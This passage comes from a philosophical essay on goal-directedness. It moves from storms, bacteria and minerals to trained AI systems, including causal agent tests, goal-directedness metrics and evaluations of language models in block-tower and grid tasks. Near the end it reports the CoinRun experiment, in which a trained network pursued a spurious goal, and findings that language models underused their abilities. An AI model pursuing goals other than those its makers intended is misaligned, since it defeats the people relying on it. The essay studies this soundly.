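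This reply makes goals more objective but moves Dennett closer to the system-property theory. If there is a real pattern in the falcon's behaviour, it consists largely in the plasticity and persistence that Braithwaite and Nagel described. They would say that the pattern makes the prediction succeed, and that the falcon would have its goal even if nobody had ever tried to predict anything.

Dennett's view differs more clearly when several goals fit. If a car follows a man down a road, further evidence might favour the prediction that it will kill him or that it will only frighten him. If every possible prediction came out the same under both goals, Dennett would accept that no further fact made one of them the right one. Adams would look for that fact in a representation and Nissen in an intention, but for the driverless car both would still have to explain what makes an internal state stand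 for the man's death rather than his fright.

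## Can storms, rivers and other non-living processes have goals?

A hurricane has no intentions, and nothing in it represents an outcome, so it can't have a goal if goals require either. Yet hurricanes resemble things that have goals. They develop from varied patches of disturbed weather into much the same rotating form, and one that weakens while crossing an island may recover over the warm water on the far side. The biologist Theodosius Dobzhansky and his co-authors wrote in 1977 that purposefulness "does not exist in nonliving nature". But when the John Templeton Foundation called for research into how goal-directed systems work, it listed hurricanes among them, alongside embryos, thermostats and human wants.

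### A bacterium and its surroundings

McShea (2012), in *Upper-directed systems*, proposes that everything that seems goal-directed, from a hungry organism to a torpedo or a developing embryo, has the same kind of organisation. In each case, a larger structure, which McShea calls a field, directs a smaller entity that moves inside it. Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, count almost any physical structure that surrounds smaller things as a field. Their examples include the Earth's magnetic field, the plastic wall of a balloon full of gas, and the laws and customs under which somebody buys a pack of gum.

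The simplest case is a bacterium near some food. The food gives off a chemical whose concentration falls with distance. *E. coli* swims in straight runs, and between runs it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Because its runs last longer when the concentration is rising, it gradually gets closer to the food. The behaviour is plastic because it works from anywhere in the gradient, and persistent because it works again after a current has carried the bacterium off course. Without the gradient, the bacterium would wander at random.

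Babcock and McShea distinguish the mechanism from the guidance. A torpedo needs its motors and circuits, but nothing inside it indicates where the ship is until sound from the ship reaches it. Young sunflowers have mechanisms that bend their stems, but they stop turning from east to west in a greenhouse with a fixed light. The theory therefore contradicts Aristotle's view that living things have their ends within them and that only artefacts get theirs from outside. Not every outside influence counts as guidance, however. When one billiard ball knocks another, neither ball surrounds the other, and such collisions don't produce plastic or persistent behaviour.

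The sunflower is a less clear case than it looks, because it turns back towards the east at night, before the sun rises. A more serious difficulty arises if a mutation makes one bacterium's runs shorter, not longer, when the concentration rises. That bacterium will swim away from the food while its neighbour swims towards it through the same gradient. Both bacteria get the same information about where the food is, so the gradient can't be what makes the food a goal for only one of them. The goal depends on the organism and not on its surroundings, as it did for Hershberger's chicks, which were still trying to reach their food after the pulleys had been exchanged.

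Babcock and McShea regard fields as a regular feature of goal-directed systems, much as an engineer might, and their account works well for that purpose because it explains how a bacterium gets to its food. But they don't define goal-directedness, so finding a field around a storm won't show whether the storm has a goal.

### Rocks, hurricanes and minerals

*Teleology and function in non-living nature* (Babcock 2023) extends the account to non-living things. A ball in a bowl moves within a gravitational field that brings it to the bottom from any starting point, so it is goal-directed, though "just barely". A river would presumably qualify too, since its water reaches the sea from many springs and flows around the hills in its way.

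Babcock argues that such cases look mechanical to us only because we understand them. Even Nagel admitted that a pendulum might well have counted as goal-directed before Newton. If biologists discovered a law that predicted a bacterium's search for food almost perfectly, the search would look more like the fall of a rock. But the bacterium would be as goal-directed as before, because nothing about it would have changed. Babcock concludes that people were wrong to take Newton's success as proof that falling rocks are not goal-directed at all.

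I think the argument is half right. A formula for how gyrfalcons fly didn't show that they weren't hunting, so being predictable doesn't rule out having a goal, but it doesn't follow that a rock has one. People once took thunder as a sign of anger, which it never was, and other things they explained by goals may never have had any either.

Babcock ranks systems by how far they can stray from a path and still return to it. A falling rock can hardly do this, so it ranks lowest. A ball in a bowl ranks a little higher, followed further up by hurricanes and then perhaps minerals. Organisms rank far above them all.

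As evidence that hurricanes are goal-directed, Babcock mentions their north-westward path from the eastern Atlantic to North America, the way they develop around rising warm air, and their anticlockwise spin in the northern hemisphere. It is unclear which of these is supposed to be the goal. Many hurricanes curve away into the open Atlantic, and we have no reason to say they have failed. If the goal is to stay strong, hurricanes pursue it badly. One that lingers stirs up cold water, which weakens it. It doesn't then head for warmer water as a bacterium heads for food, but goes mostly where the surrounding winds carry it.

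The mineralogist Robert Hazen and his colleagues proposed in 2008 that minerals evolve. The dust clouds that formed the planets contained about a dozen minerals. Heat and water turned these into the roughly 250 found in meteorites, and the Earth now has around 5,000. Babcock calls the early stage persistent and plastic because it reliably produced the same 250 out of thousands of possible minerals, wherever the particles started and however they were disturbed.

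But similar ingredients in similar conditions usually give similar results. Persistence also requires a change that makes up for a disturbance. If a lump of dust never got hot enough to form one of the 250 minerals, nothing in it would respond by producing more heat. Babcock offers the example as speculation, and quotes the geologist Minik Rosing's objection that mineral species, unlike living ones, don't depend on passing on information. The same minerals will form again whenever the same conditions recur.

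### Storms as attractors

Heylighen's definition of a goal excludes some of these cases, because it counts only far-from-equilibrium attractors, states that need a continuing flow of energy or material to maintain. An attractor's basin of attraction is the range of states from which the system will return to it.

The bottom of a bowl is an attractor for a marble. Its basin is the inside of the bowl, since a marble that goes over the rim won't come back. But a marble at the bottom needs no supply of energy to stay there, and neither does a rock that has fallen to the ground, so on this definition neither has a goal.

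A mature hurricane does meet Heylighen's definition. Warm, moist air rises near its centre, the water vapour condenses and releases heat, and the pressure at the surface falls, which draws in more moist air from over the sea. The circulation can recover from a brief disruption, but the hurricane dies out over land or cold water because it loses this supply. A whirlpool behind a boulder in a river also qualifies, because it forms again after somebody drags a paddle through it and disappears when the river dries up. The definition therefore deals with marbles better than plasticity and persistence do, but it still includes many things that few people would say have goals.

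Barandiaran and Rama object that if goals are simply attractors, a system can't make errors, because whatever state it ends up in must have been its goal. They say this would ultimately make death the primary goal of a living thing. Heylighen can answer the point about death because he identifies goals with far-from-equilibrium attractors, and a dead body needs no flow of energy to stay dead. He can also allow for one kind of failure, in which something pushes a system out of its basin. He has more trouble with Bedau's faulty thermostat, which holds a room at 35 degrees. With the heating on, 35 degrees is as much a far-from-equilibrium attractor as 20 would have been, so on his account the thermostat isn't failing.

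A stricter test would exclude storms and whirlpools. In *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, Watson looks for delayed gratification, in which a system accepts a short-term loss that leads to a long-term gain. A marble in a dip on a hillside will never climb a centimetre to roll down a hundred metres, but a person will walk away from a locked front door to try the back door.

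Most of Hershberger's chicks with reversed feedback would fail this test, since few learned to walk away from their food to reach it, yet food was clearly their goal. Delayed gratification is therefore better used as Watson uses it, to measure how well a system solves problems, than as a requirement for having a goal.

### Measuring persistence and plasticity

If some systems are more goal-directed than others, we should be able to measure the difference. In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) propose one number to measure persistence and another to measure plasticity.

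They treat persistence as a bias towards the goal. Suppose that a system makes *N* moves, of which *G* bring it closer to the goal, and let *R* be the proportion of moves that would do so by chance. Then:

persistence = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*)

On an open line, half of all random moves lead towards the goal, so *R* is 0.5. A system that moves towards its goal 75 times out of 100 then has a persistence of 0.5. One that always moves towards it scores 1, and one that moves at random scores about 0. Walls and edges change *R*. In a corner where every move leads closer to the goal, *R* is 1, and persistence is undefined because the formula would divide by zero.

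Plasticity concerns how much further a system travels when it starts further away. Lee and McShea plot the length of the path against the starting distance, fit a straight line and divide 1 by its slope. If a system travels 50 cm more for every extra 10 cm of starting distance, the slope is 5 and its plasticity is 0.2. A system that always goes straight to its goal scores 1. Oddly, a torpedo that always circled for a kilometre before going straight to the ship would also score 1, because the extra kilometre raises the line without making it steeper.

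Lee and McShea tried their measures on a person following a heat gradient and on *E. coli* in a narrow channel where an attractive chemical was more concentrated towards one end. They recorded each bacterium's position every half second, excluded tracks shorter than two seconds, and divided the channel into bands so that the concentration varied little within each. In most bands, persistence was about 0.04, so only about 52 moves in 100 went towards the higher concentration. Persistence was close to 0 at one end of the channel and higher at the other, probably because excluding short tracks removed more of those that ran off the edge of the picture.

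Biologists can use such numbers to compare species, or the same species in different surroundings, without first agreeing on a definition. The numbers are also some evidence that goal-directedness may be two properties, persistence and plasticity. In Lee and McShea's example, somebody who always has the goal in mind but approaches it in tiny zigzags has high persistence and low plasticity. Somebody who mostly makes small random movements but occasionally heads straight for the goal has low persistence and high plasticity.

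The measures don't identify a system's goal. If a bacterium is attracted to both food and light, a researcher interested in its attraction to food has to correct for the effect of the light, and vice versa. Lee and McShea designed the measures for systems that people already agree are goal-directed, and they set no score above which a system counts as having a goal.

We can't settle the disputed cases with these numbers alone. A falling rock, for example, moves only towards the ground, and its path is exactly as long as its starting distance. If *R* is 0.5, the rock scores 1 for both persistence and plasticity, while the bacterium's persistence is only 0.04. But Lee and McShea also require a correction for forces that have nothing to do with the goal. If gravity is such a force, every chance move would also be downwards, so *R* is 1 and the rock's persistence is undefined. To choose between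 these results, we would first have to settle the disputed question of whether gravity is directing the rock to a goal or merely making it fall.

Babcock puts the rock at the bottom of the scale, so the scale must measure something other than persistence, closer to what McShea calls freedom, the tendency of an entity to wander under purely local influences. McShea (2016), in *Freedom and purpose in biology*, argues that goal-directed behaviour arises when freedom and outside direction are in balance. A falling rock has too little freedom, a speck of dust in a draught has too little direction, and a bacterium has some of both. This account gives more plausible results than persistence alone, but ranking storms and bacteria this way would also require a way to measure freedom.

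### Does a goal in everything mean a goal in nothing?

Treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree may answer Nagel's worry that a concept true of nearly every process would not help us tell processes apart. Rocks, birds and planets all have mass, but the concept is still useful because they have different amounts of it. Similarly, it might be uninformative to call both a rock and a falcon goal-directed, but informative to say how goal-directed each is.

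We can put birds and planets on a single scale of mass, and their masses help to explain how they move. Goal-directedness still lacks an agreed scale, since the proposed ones disagree about a falling rock. It also isn't clear that a system's position on any of them explains something that its mechanism doesn't.

A property that comes in degrees can also have a threshold. Height varies continuously, but that doesn't make a very short man slightly tall. So even if persistence and plasticity vary continuously, a marble with a little of both need not be slightly goal-directed.

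If goals are a matter of degree, nobody has to say exactly when a lineage of organisms first acquired them, or how many sensors a machine needs to have one. The drawback is that even the most obvious contrasts become differences of degree. Babcock accepts this, and holds that even a falling rock and a human decision differ only in degree, though profoundly.

### Behaviour that occurs because it works

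Anyone who wants a boundary around life needs a difference in kind between organisms and storms. Bedau looked for one in benefit. Larry Wright, who used plankton to distinguish goals from functions, looked instead at how the behaviour comes about. On his analysis of the 1970s, something does *B* for the sake of a goal *G* if and only if:

1. *B* tends to bring about *G*;
2. *B* occurs because it tends to bring about *G*.

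A falcon swerves because swerving tends to lead to catching the pigeon. This tendency exists before the catch, and even if the pigeon escapes, so Wright's account requires neither backward causation nor success. A marble's rolling also tends to bring it to the bottom of the bowl, but the marble rolls because the bowl slopes, not because rolling has this tendency.

It is harder to say what makes the "because" true. Natural selection is one possible source. Falcons swerve after prey today partly because swerving helped their ancestors catch prey and so leave more offspring. Learning is another, when an animal repeats a movement that got it food before. Engineers chose a missile's steering mechanism because of what it tends to do.

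Storms don't inherit anything from earlier storms, so selection seems unable to give them goals. But some philosophers think that selection doesn't require reproduction. When waves grind the stones on a beach together, the harder ones last longer, so hard stones are there because hardness tends to preserve them. Justin Garson, whose theory of function uses a broad notion of selection, excludes the stones because they interact too little to form a population. Babcock reports the philosopher Pierrick Bourrat's reply, which uses Darwin's example of two plants at the edge of a desert. A drought may kill one and spare the other even if they never compete, so selection doesn't seem to need a population.

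Even if Bourrat is right, the stones have at most functional properties, because being hard isn't something a stone does. Wright said that a chair has a function but no goal, since it can't act. Babcock adds that quartz changes its crystal structure at 573°C and so remains quartz while other minerals break down. This is at least a change, and Babcock notes that Wright, too, suggested that a lump of quartz could be teleological. Wright's analysis therefore doesn't guarantee that teleology is limited to living things.

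Taken literally, Wright's two conditions imply that a candle flame has the goal of staying alight. The flame's heat melts wax, which climbs the wick and burns, so melting wax tends to keep the flame alight. The flame is also melting wax now because the wax it melted a few seconds ago kept it alight. A hurricane drawing in moist air meets the same conditions.

We could read the "because" in Wright's analysis more strictly and require behaviour to change when it no longer helps. In a draught, a flame may melt one side of the candle so fast that the wax runs off before it can burn. The flame goes on melting that side, although this makes it burn out sooner. On this reading, the flame and the hurricane have no goals, but a missile that adjusts its course has one, even if the missile came together by accident. These results are more plausible, but the boundary is no longer between the living and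 the non-living.

### Systems that keep themselves going

Other philosophers think that goals begin with self-maintenance, the work a system does to keep itself in existence. A flame seems to do some of this work. Babcock writes that, to exclude it, Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich distinguished mere cycles, such as flames, hurricanes and the circulation of water between sea and sky, from the "closure" of organisms. An organism's parts channel flows of energy and material, and those flows build and repair the parts. Artery walls, for example, channel the blood, which carries materials that repair them. By contrast, a flame depends on a wick that it didn't make and slowly destroys.

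Barandiaran and Rama similarly contrast organisms, which produce their own parts and separate themselves from their surroundings, with simpler structures such as vortices. They also use self-maintenance to explain function. In their view, the heart is supposed to pump because the liver and lungs can keep working only if it does, and the heart depends on them in return. Garson objects that such theories count too many things as functions, because panic disorder helps to maintain itself and would therefore have a function.

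Rivers are hard to classify. Barandiaran and Rama compare a single habit to a riverbed, which channels the water while the water cuts it deeper. A river also helps to build its own banks, because floods drop silt along its edges. Barandiaran and Rama don't think that one self-reinforcing habit is enough, and require a web of habits that depend on each other. Even a bacterium has enormously more interdependent parts than a river with its bed and banks, but this looks like another difference of degree.

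For goal-directed behaviour, as opposed to merely staying alive, Barandiaran and Rama set three requirements:

1. Initiation: the behaviour must come to depend on the goal. Somebody who happens upon a 50-euro note wasn't walking down the street in order to find it, but she does bend down in order to pick it up.
2. Modulatory execution: the agent must be able to make up for disturbances, or to switch to another method when something blocks the first.
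3. Termination: after success, the agent must move on to something else. After failure, it must try again in a way that is sensitive to the goal, or give up and turn to another goal. A faulty washing machine that repeats the same programme for ever does neither.

A falcon meets all three when it sets off after a pigeon, follows the pigeon's turns and looks for another if it loses the first. A hurricane meets at most part of the second. Its formation isn't shaped by any outcome, no success would cause it to move on, and it doesn't try anything else when it reaches land. A candle flame meets no more of them than a hurricane does, since it burns in much the same way until the wax or air runs out.

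These requirements describe animals well, but they would be too strict as a general account of goals. A kidney never finishes regulating the water in the blood, so it can't succeed and then move on to something else. Barandiaran and Rama also hold that a robot that stops after completing a task may be indifferent to its success, and that failure typically has no consequences for a machine. But a missile turns to follow an aircraft regardless of what would happen to the missile if it missed.

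Some living things also have goals that don't help to maintain them. Pacific salmon swim hundreds of kilometres upstream to spawn, and die soon afterwards. The individual fish pursues this goal, even if we could say that spawning maintains the species.

### A falcon without a past

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning struck a dead tree in a swamp and accidentally turned it into a physical duplicate of him. Suppose the lightning instead produces a duplicate of a falcon, and the duplicate chases a passing pigeon.

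If goals require a history of natural selection, the duplicate falcon doesn't have the goal of catching the pigeon, because it has no ancestors. But it follows every turn the pigeon makes, and any experiment on what its swerves depend on would give the same result as for an ordinary falcon. Tugby seems correct that an accidental system with the right organisation would arguably be goal-directed.

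Wright's analysis can soon apply to the duplicate. Within a minute, the duplicate's heart is beating partly because earlier beats supplied the heart muscle with oxygen. Once the bird has learned something from a chase, its swerves may also occur because of what earlier swerves achieved. But it would be strange if the bird had a goal in its second chase but not in its first. The strict reading avoids this result because the bird adjusts its swerves to the pigeon from the start.

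On the self-maintenance account, the duplicate is goal-directed from the first moment, because goal-directedness depends on how a system is organised now. Barandiaran and Rama present this independence from evolutionary history as an advantage. The duplicate repairs its tissues and will look for another pigeon if the first escapes.

But an ordinary falcon both maintains itself and steers towards its prey, so the example doesn't show which of these gives the chase its goal. Suppose that the duplicate is slightly imperfect and can't digest anything. It will starve in a few days even if it catches the pigeon. A defender of the self-maintenance account could say that hunting normally keeps falcons alive, but this appeals to other falcons, with which the duplicate has no connection. The duplicate still turns whenever the pigeon turns, so it is hard to deny that it is hunting.

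## Do these accounts apply to systems that learn?

A hungry rat in a cage presses a lever by chance, and a food pellet drops out. Over the next hour the rat presses the lever more and more often. Psychologists call this operant conditioning, in which the consequences of a behaviour change how often the animal repeats it. The rat's pressing seems directed at food, but we can also explain it without mentioning a goal, by saying that earlier presses brought pellets and that rats tend to repeat what has brought them food.

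The psychologist B. F. Skinner claimed that operant behaviour "is essentially the field of purpose". Ringen (1976), in *Explanation, Teleology, and Operant Behaviorism*, examined this claim using the philosopher Charles Taylor's analysis of everyday talk about goals. Charles Taylor (not the Richard Taylor who criticised the 1943 paper) held, roughly, that to explain behaviour by a goal is to say it occurred because the goal required it. Ringen thought this analysis gave Skinner some fairly limited support. It also clarified how operant behaviour differs from respondent behaviour, such as salivation, which a stimulus triggers whatever the results.

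The sociologist Douglas Porpora criticised Ringen's view in 1980 and objected that Larry Wright's analysis, on which behaviour occurs because it tends to bring about its goal, is ambiguous. The rat illustrates one possible ambiguity. If the experimenter disconnects the food dispenser, the rat will keep pressing the lever for a while because pressing *used to* bring food. Even before the disconnection, each press depended on the results of earlier presses, not on whether it would itself bring food. So "because it tends to bring food" could refer to the lever's present tendency or only to its past results.

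Ringen replied in *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology* (1985) that the ambiguity helps Wright, whose analysis can accommodate some counterexamples to Porpora's. But to Ringen, the common-sense treatment of these counterexamples suggested that goals are closely connected with beliefs and desires, which could count against his own earlier view. We would naturally say that the rat at the disconnected lever wants food and still believes that pressing will produce it.

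Psychologists can test whether a rat's lever-pressing is goal-directed without relying on what the rat believes. After training, they make the food unattractive, for example by making the rat ill when it eats some, and then return the rat to the lever with the dispenser disconnected. If the rat now presses less, its pressing depends on the food's present value. If it presses as much as before, the pressing is a habit. Two rats with the same history of rewards could give different results, so knowing that reward shaped a behaviour isn't enough to tell whether the behaviour has a goal now.

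*Adaptation, Teleology, and Selection by Consequences* treats reinforcement, the strengthening of behaviour by reward, as a selection process like natural selection, and argues that such processes are neither mechanistic nor teleological. A rat trained by reinforcement could still have a goal, just as falcons try to catch pigeons even though natural selection did not aim to produce falcons.

### The training process and the trained system

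It is easier to separate learning from its product in a machine, because we can switch the learning off. Suppose a computer program repeatedly adjusts a number *θ*, a parameter of some system, by this rule:

new *θ* = *θ* − 0.2(*θ* − 3)

If *θ* starts at 8, it moves to 7, then 6.2, then 5.56, and after twenty steps it is at 3.06. If we then change it to 5, ten more steps bring it back to about 3.2. The process is plastic and persistent with respect to *θ* = 3. It also has a control link, because the program measures how far *θ* is from 3 and we could disconnect that measurement from the adjustment. Natural selection contains nothing that measures how far falcons are from an ideal falcon, so there is a stronger case for ascribing a goal to this training process than to natural selection.

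Once training stops, *θ* stays where it is. If somebody changes it to 5 then, it remains at 5.

Whether the trained system has a goal depends on what *θ* does in it. Suppose *θ* is the constant output of a heater, and the training took place in the heated room when it was −10 degrees outside. An output of 3 degrees an hour keeps the room at 20 in that weather. When it is 0 outside, the same output takes the room to 30 degrees and nothing corrects it, so the heater isn't persistent, even though the training was.

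Suppose that *θ* is the constant *N* in a missile's steering rule, which sets how sharply the missile turns to follow its target, an aircraft. After training, *N* stays at 3, but the missile still turns when the aircraft does. Its behaviour is persistent with respect to hitting the aircraft even though its parameter is fixed. The missile doesn't have the goal of keeping *N* at 3, because if somebody changed *N* to −3, it would steer away from the aircraft and do nothing to restore the old value.

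The same training process moved the same number to 3 in both cases, but only the missile follows a target afterwards. On the system-property theory, this difference in present organisation matters. Someone who thinks goals depend on history could say that the heater's output is 3 because this kept the room at 20, so the output is for keeping it there. That is a reasonable claim about function, but the heater still doesn't respond to the weather.

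In real training, the program measures how badly the system does on examples, or how much reward it gets, and adjusts many parameters to improve the result, usually without anyone having specified their best values. We may therefore know exactly how the training worked without knowing what the trained system will pursue.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test. On this test, an agent is roughly a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule that determines what the system does in each situation. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

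Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends three times out of four and slips the opposite way once. If it heads right, its chance of getting cheese is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the mouse heads left, its chance of getting the cheese is only 30%. Suppose the experimenter now puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time. A mouse that learns to head left has changed its policy because its actions have different results. The experimenter could also keep the original cheese placement and make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the opposite way from the one it chose. The mouse would then have to set off to the left to have a 70% chance of getting the cheese.

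The change has to last long enough for the mouse to learn about it. Moving the cheese once, without any sign of the change, would only show that the mouse could be unlucky. Kenton and colleagues describe the mouse as "aware" of the change, but it can become aware in their sense by learning from repeated trials, so the test doesn't presuppose an intention. The mouse's goal doesn't have to be known beforehand either. Somebody has to choose the variables, but given those and the results of enough experiments, their algorithms identify which variables are decisions and which outcomes those decisions serve.

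A thermostat fails the test because, if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, it would keep switching the cooler on when the room was cold. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it as a single agent. They treat reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a system to get more reward, similarly. The training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't, because it can no longer adapt. They conclude that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever created them.

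This conclusion conflicts with the idea that having a goal is a property of a system as it is now. The trained missile would fail the test because it wouldn't learn to compensate if somebody reversed its rudder, but it still turns whenever the aircraft turns. Although its policy is fixed, its actions adapt to the aircraft, which is all that Nagel's theory requires.

Hershberger's chicks are a more awkward case for the causal test. Most of them hadn't adapted to the reversed pulleys by the end of the experiment, although they were clearly after food. Kenton and colleagues could say that the chicks needed more experience, but we can ascribe the goal without knowing whether they would ever have learned. The test therefore seems to identify the ability to find a new way of reaching a goal when the old way stops working, which is more demanding than having a goal. Passing the test is good evidence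 of a goal, but a system that fails may have one too.

A system's policy can also change while its parameters stay fixed. If the system has a memory, it may detect during a task that its controls work backwards, and change what it does next. Language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text, can do something similar when their input includes a statement that "left" now means "right".

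### How much does assuming a goal help us predict behaviour?

Dennett held that we may ascribe goals to a system when this helps to predict what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose a set of decisions and a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome the system might be pursuing.
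2. For each level of success that is possible, find the most random policy that achieves it. This allows for clumsy agents as well as perfect ones, and assumes as little as possible about how they behave.
3. Find which of these policies best predicts the system's actual behaviour, and measure how much better it does than treating every action as equally likely.

For a single decision, the policies in the second step give each action a probability proportional to exp(*βU*), where *U* is the action's expected utility and *β* measures how reliably the system chooses the action with the highest expected utility. All actions are equally likely when *β* is 0, and the system almost always chooses the best one when *β* is large.

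Suppose that a mouse has to go left or right and goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. The best prediction in the set is also 90%. To find how accurate it is, we take the average logarithm of the probability it gives to what the mouse actually does, then subtract the same average for a random guess:

0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.325 + 0.693 ≈ 0.37

Scores are in nats, each about 1.44 bits. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0, and one that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19.

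These numbers measure evidence. If the mouse goes towards the cheese on nine trials out of ten, that sequence of moves is about 40 times as probable under the hypothesis that it does so with a probability of 90% as under random choice. Overconfidence lowers the score, so a prediction that this mouse would go towards the cheese 99% of the time would beat a random guess by only 0.22 nats per trial.

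The method works for a system with fixed parameters and does not depend on who made the system or why. Multiplying all the utilities by the same number does not change the score. Oddly, a mouse that *avoids* the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

The marble in a bowl is a greater difficulty. We can treat its direction as a choice between left and right that depends on which side of the bowl it is on. Since it always starts rolling towards the bottom, it scores 0.69, the same as a mouse that always reaches the cheese. The measure doesn't solve the equilibrium problem, because it compares the prediction only with a random guess and not with what we could have predicted from the slope.

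The measure also has trouble with failure. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores 0 for an outcome it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets cheese, so the measure doesn't distinguish searching for cheese from wandering about. Scheffler's example of a cat at an empty hole raises the same problem. MacDermott and colleagues can say that the score measures only the evidence for a goal, and that a mouse may have a goal even if a particular set of variables provides no evidence of it.

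### Which of the possible goals?

MacDermott and colleagues also search through many utility functions for the one that predicts behaviour best. They tested this on a grid four squares high and ten wide. An agent had to cross from one top corner to the other without entering the cliff squares between them, and wind sometimes pushed it upwards. They enlarged the goal area from one square to four and calculated the best policy each time. The score for the actual goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because many policies succeed when the target is large. The score for the best-fitting goal they could find stayed between 32 and 36.

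This is because the best policy for a large goal area heads for its nearest squares. Its behaviour is therefore strong evidence for the narrower goal of reaching those squares, although MacDermott and colleagues calculated the policy for the whole area. We could try to tell the two goals apart by blocking the nearest squares and seeing whether the agent went to the others. But the result would depend on what the policy did in a situation that never arose while the agent was following it.

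If the set of possible goals is rich enough, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by considering only goals about the outcomes of actions, not the actions themselves. The score may still be misleadingly low if the outcomes considered leave out the one the system is pursuing.

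Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no list of goals could be fine-grained enough. A mouse that goes to some cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or just something to relieve its hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. We can always add another condition to a description of the goal and ask whether the mouse's goal includes it. They also point out that calculating a score becomes much harder when two mice respond to each other, because the best move for each depends on what the other will do. They conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure, and that a score indicates only how well a formal model fits a system.

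Their argument is strong against anyone who treats a single score as a complete description of a system's goals, but it doesn't establish that there is no fact about those goals to measure. If we replaced the cheese with nuts and the mouse went to them just as eagerly, we would learn that its approach didn't depend on cheese in particular. Some questions may have no answer, such as whether the goal is this piece of cheese or any identical one, because nothing in the mouse distinguishes the two. In that case the mouse still has a goal, but it is less specific than our descriptions of it.

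In a well-known 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues used the same sort of intervention. They trained a small neural network by reward to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they later placed it elsewhere, the character often ran past it and continued to the end, still avoiding the obstacles.

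The training behaviour had fitted two goals equally well, getting the coin and getting to the end of the level. MacDermott and colleagues cite the experiment in connection with "spurious" goals, which predict behaviour well only in the circumstances already observed. Their measure couldn't have distinguished the two goals in the original levels, because whenever the character reached one it also reached the other.

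Under Kenton and colleagues' test, the training process was directed at getting the coin. If the coin had been elsewhere during training, reaching it would still have produced the reward, and the process would have shaped the network differently. But the trained network headed for something at or near the end of the level. Like the weapon that followed medics, it was competent at something other than what its makers wanted. On the system-property theory, this was already true before anybody moved the coin, because it depended on what the network would have responded to.

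### Do language models use their abilities?

A language model can act in the world, or in a game, if another program carries out the commands it writes. People usually set its goal in a prompt, the text it starts from, much as they set a thermostat's goal with a dial.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully such models use their abilities in pursuit of the goal they are given. They objected that earlier measures confused this with how well a system performs, since a system with poor abilities may do badly however hard it tries. Their formula is:

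goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure each any number of times, with a typical error of about 10%. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a model averages 16 cm but would average 17 cm if it measured as carefully as it can. Its score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5. A model that averaged 16 cm and could do no better would score 1.

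To estimate what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues asked it only to find the height of a block, then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower task with errors of the size it had made. They used the same approach for dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, for building such towers, and for a task that combined measuring, dividing and building. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using three, four and five blocks and running each task 30 times.

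Most models didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. The Gemini models generally did better when Everitt and colleagues led them through the same steps one at a time, so longer conversations didn't fully explain the decline. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities would allow.

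Some of the tasks tested persistence more directly. When the models had to build two towers, the environment replaced 20% of their actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia. In one transcript, a model tried to pick up block *a* and ended up holding block *b*. It put *b* down and picked up *a*, which is the kind of compensating change that Braithwaite and Nagel described. But it then put *a* on the wrong block, contrary to the plan it had just worked out, and did not correct the mistake, so it finished with a tower of 5.1 cm when 8.9 cm was possible.

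The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar when Everitt and colleagues counted how often models measured a block and, except for the Gemini models, when they observed whether a model would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This is some evidence that the score reflects a stable property of each model and not just a feature of one task.

But the score doesn't show what a model's goal is, because the formula uses the goal given in the prompt. A thermostat would presumably score 1, since it never does less than it can. A model that stops measuring early might be pursuing the given goal weakly, or it might also tend to finish quickly. Everitt and colleagues raise the second possibility, since developers may have trained models to keep their answers short. The method also assumes that a small task takes less motivation than a large one. If a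 model was careless in the measuring test, its abilities would look worse than they were, and its score on the larger task would be too high.

### A useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied the behaviour and internal workings of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. The model was given a text map of a grid and moved one square at a time towards a goal square. It made ten attempts at each of 300 grids, which were 7 to 15 squares across and ranged from completely open to maze-like.

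The model chose the best move less often in larger grids and in grids with more walls. But it did about equally well when Arghal and colleagues rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start and the goal. That consistency is good evidence of plasticity, because the model wasn't just following a habit such as moving right, as the CoinRun network may have been.

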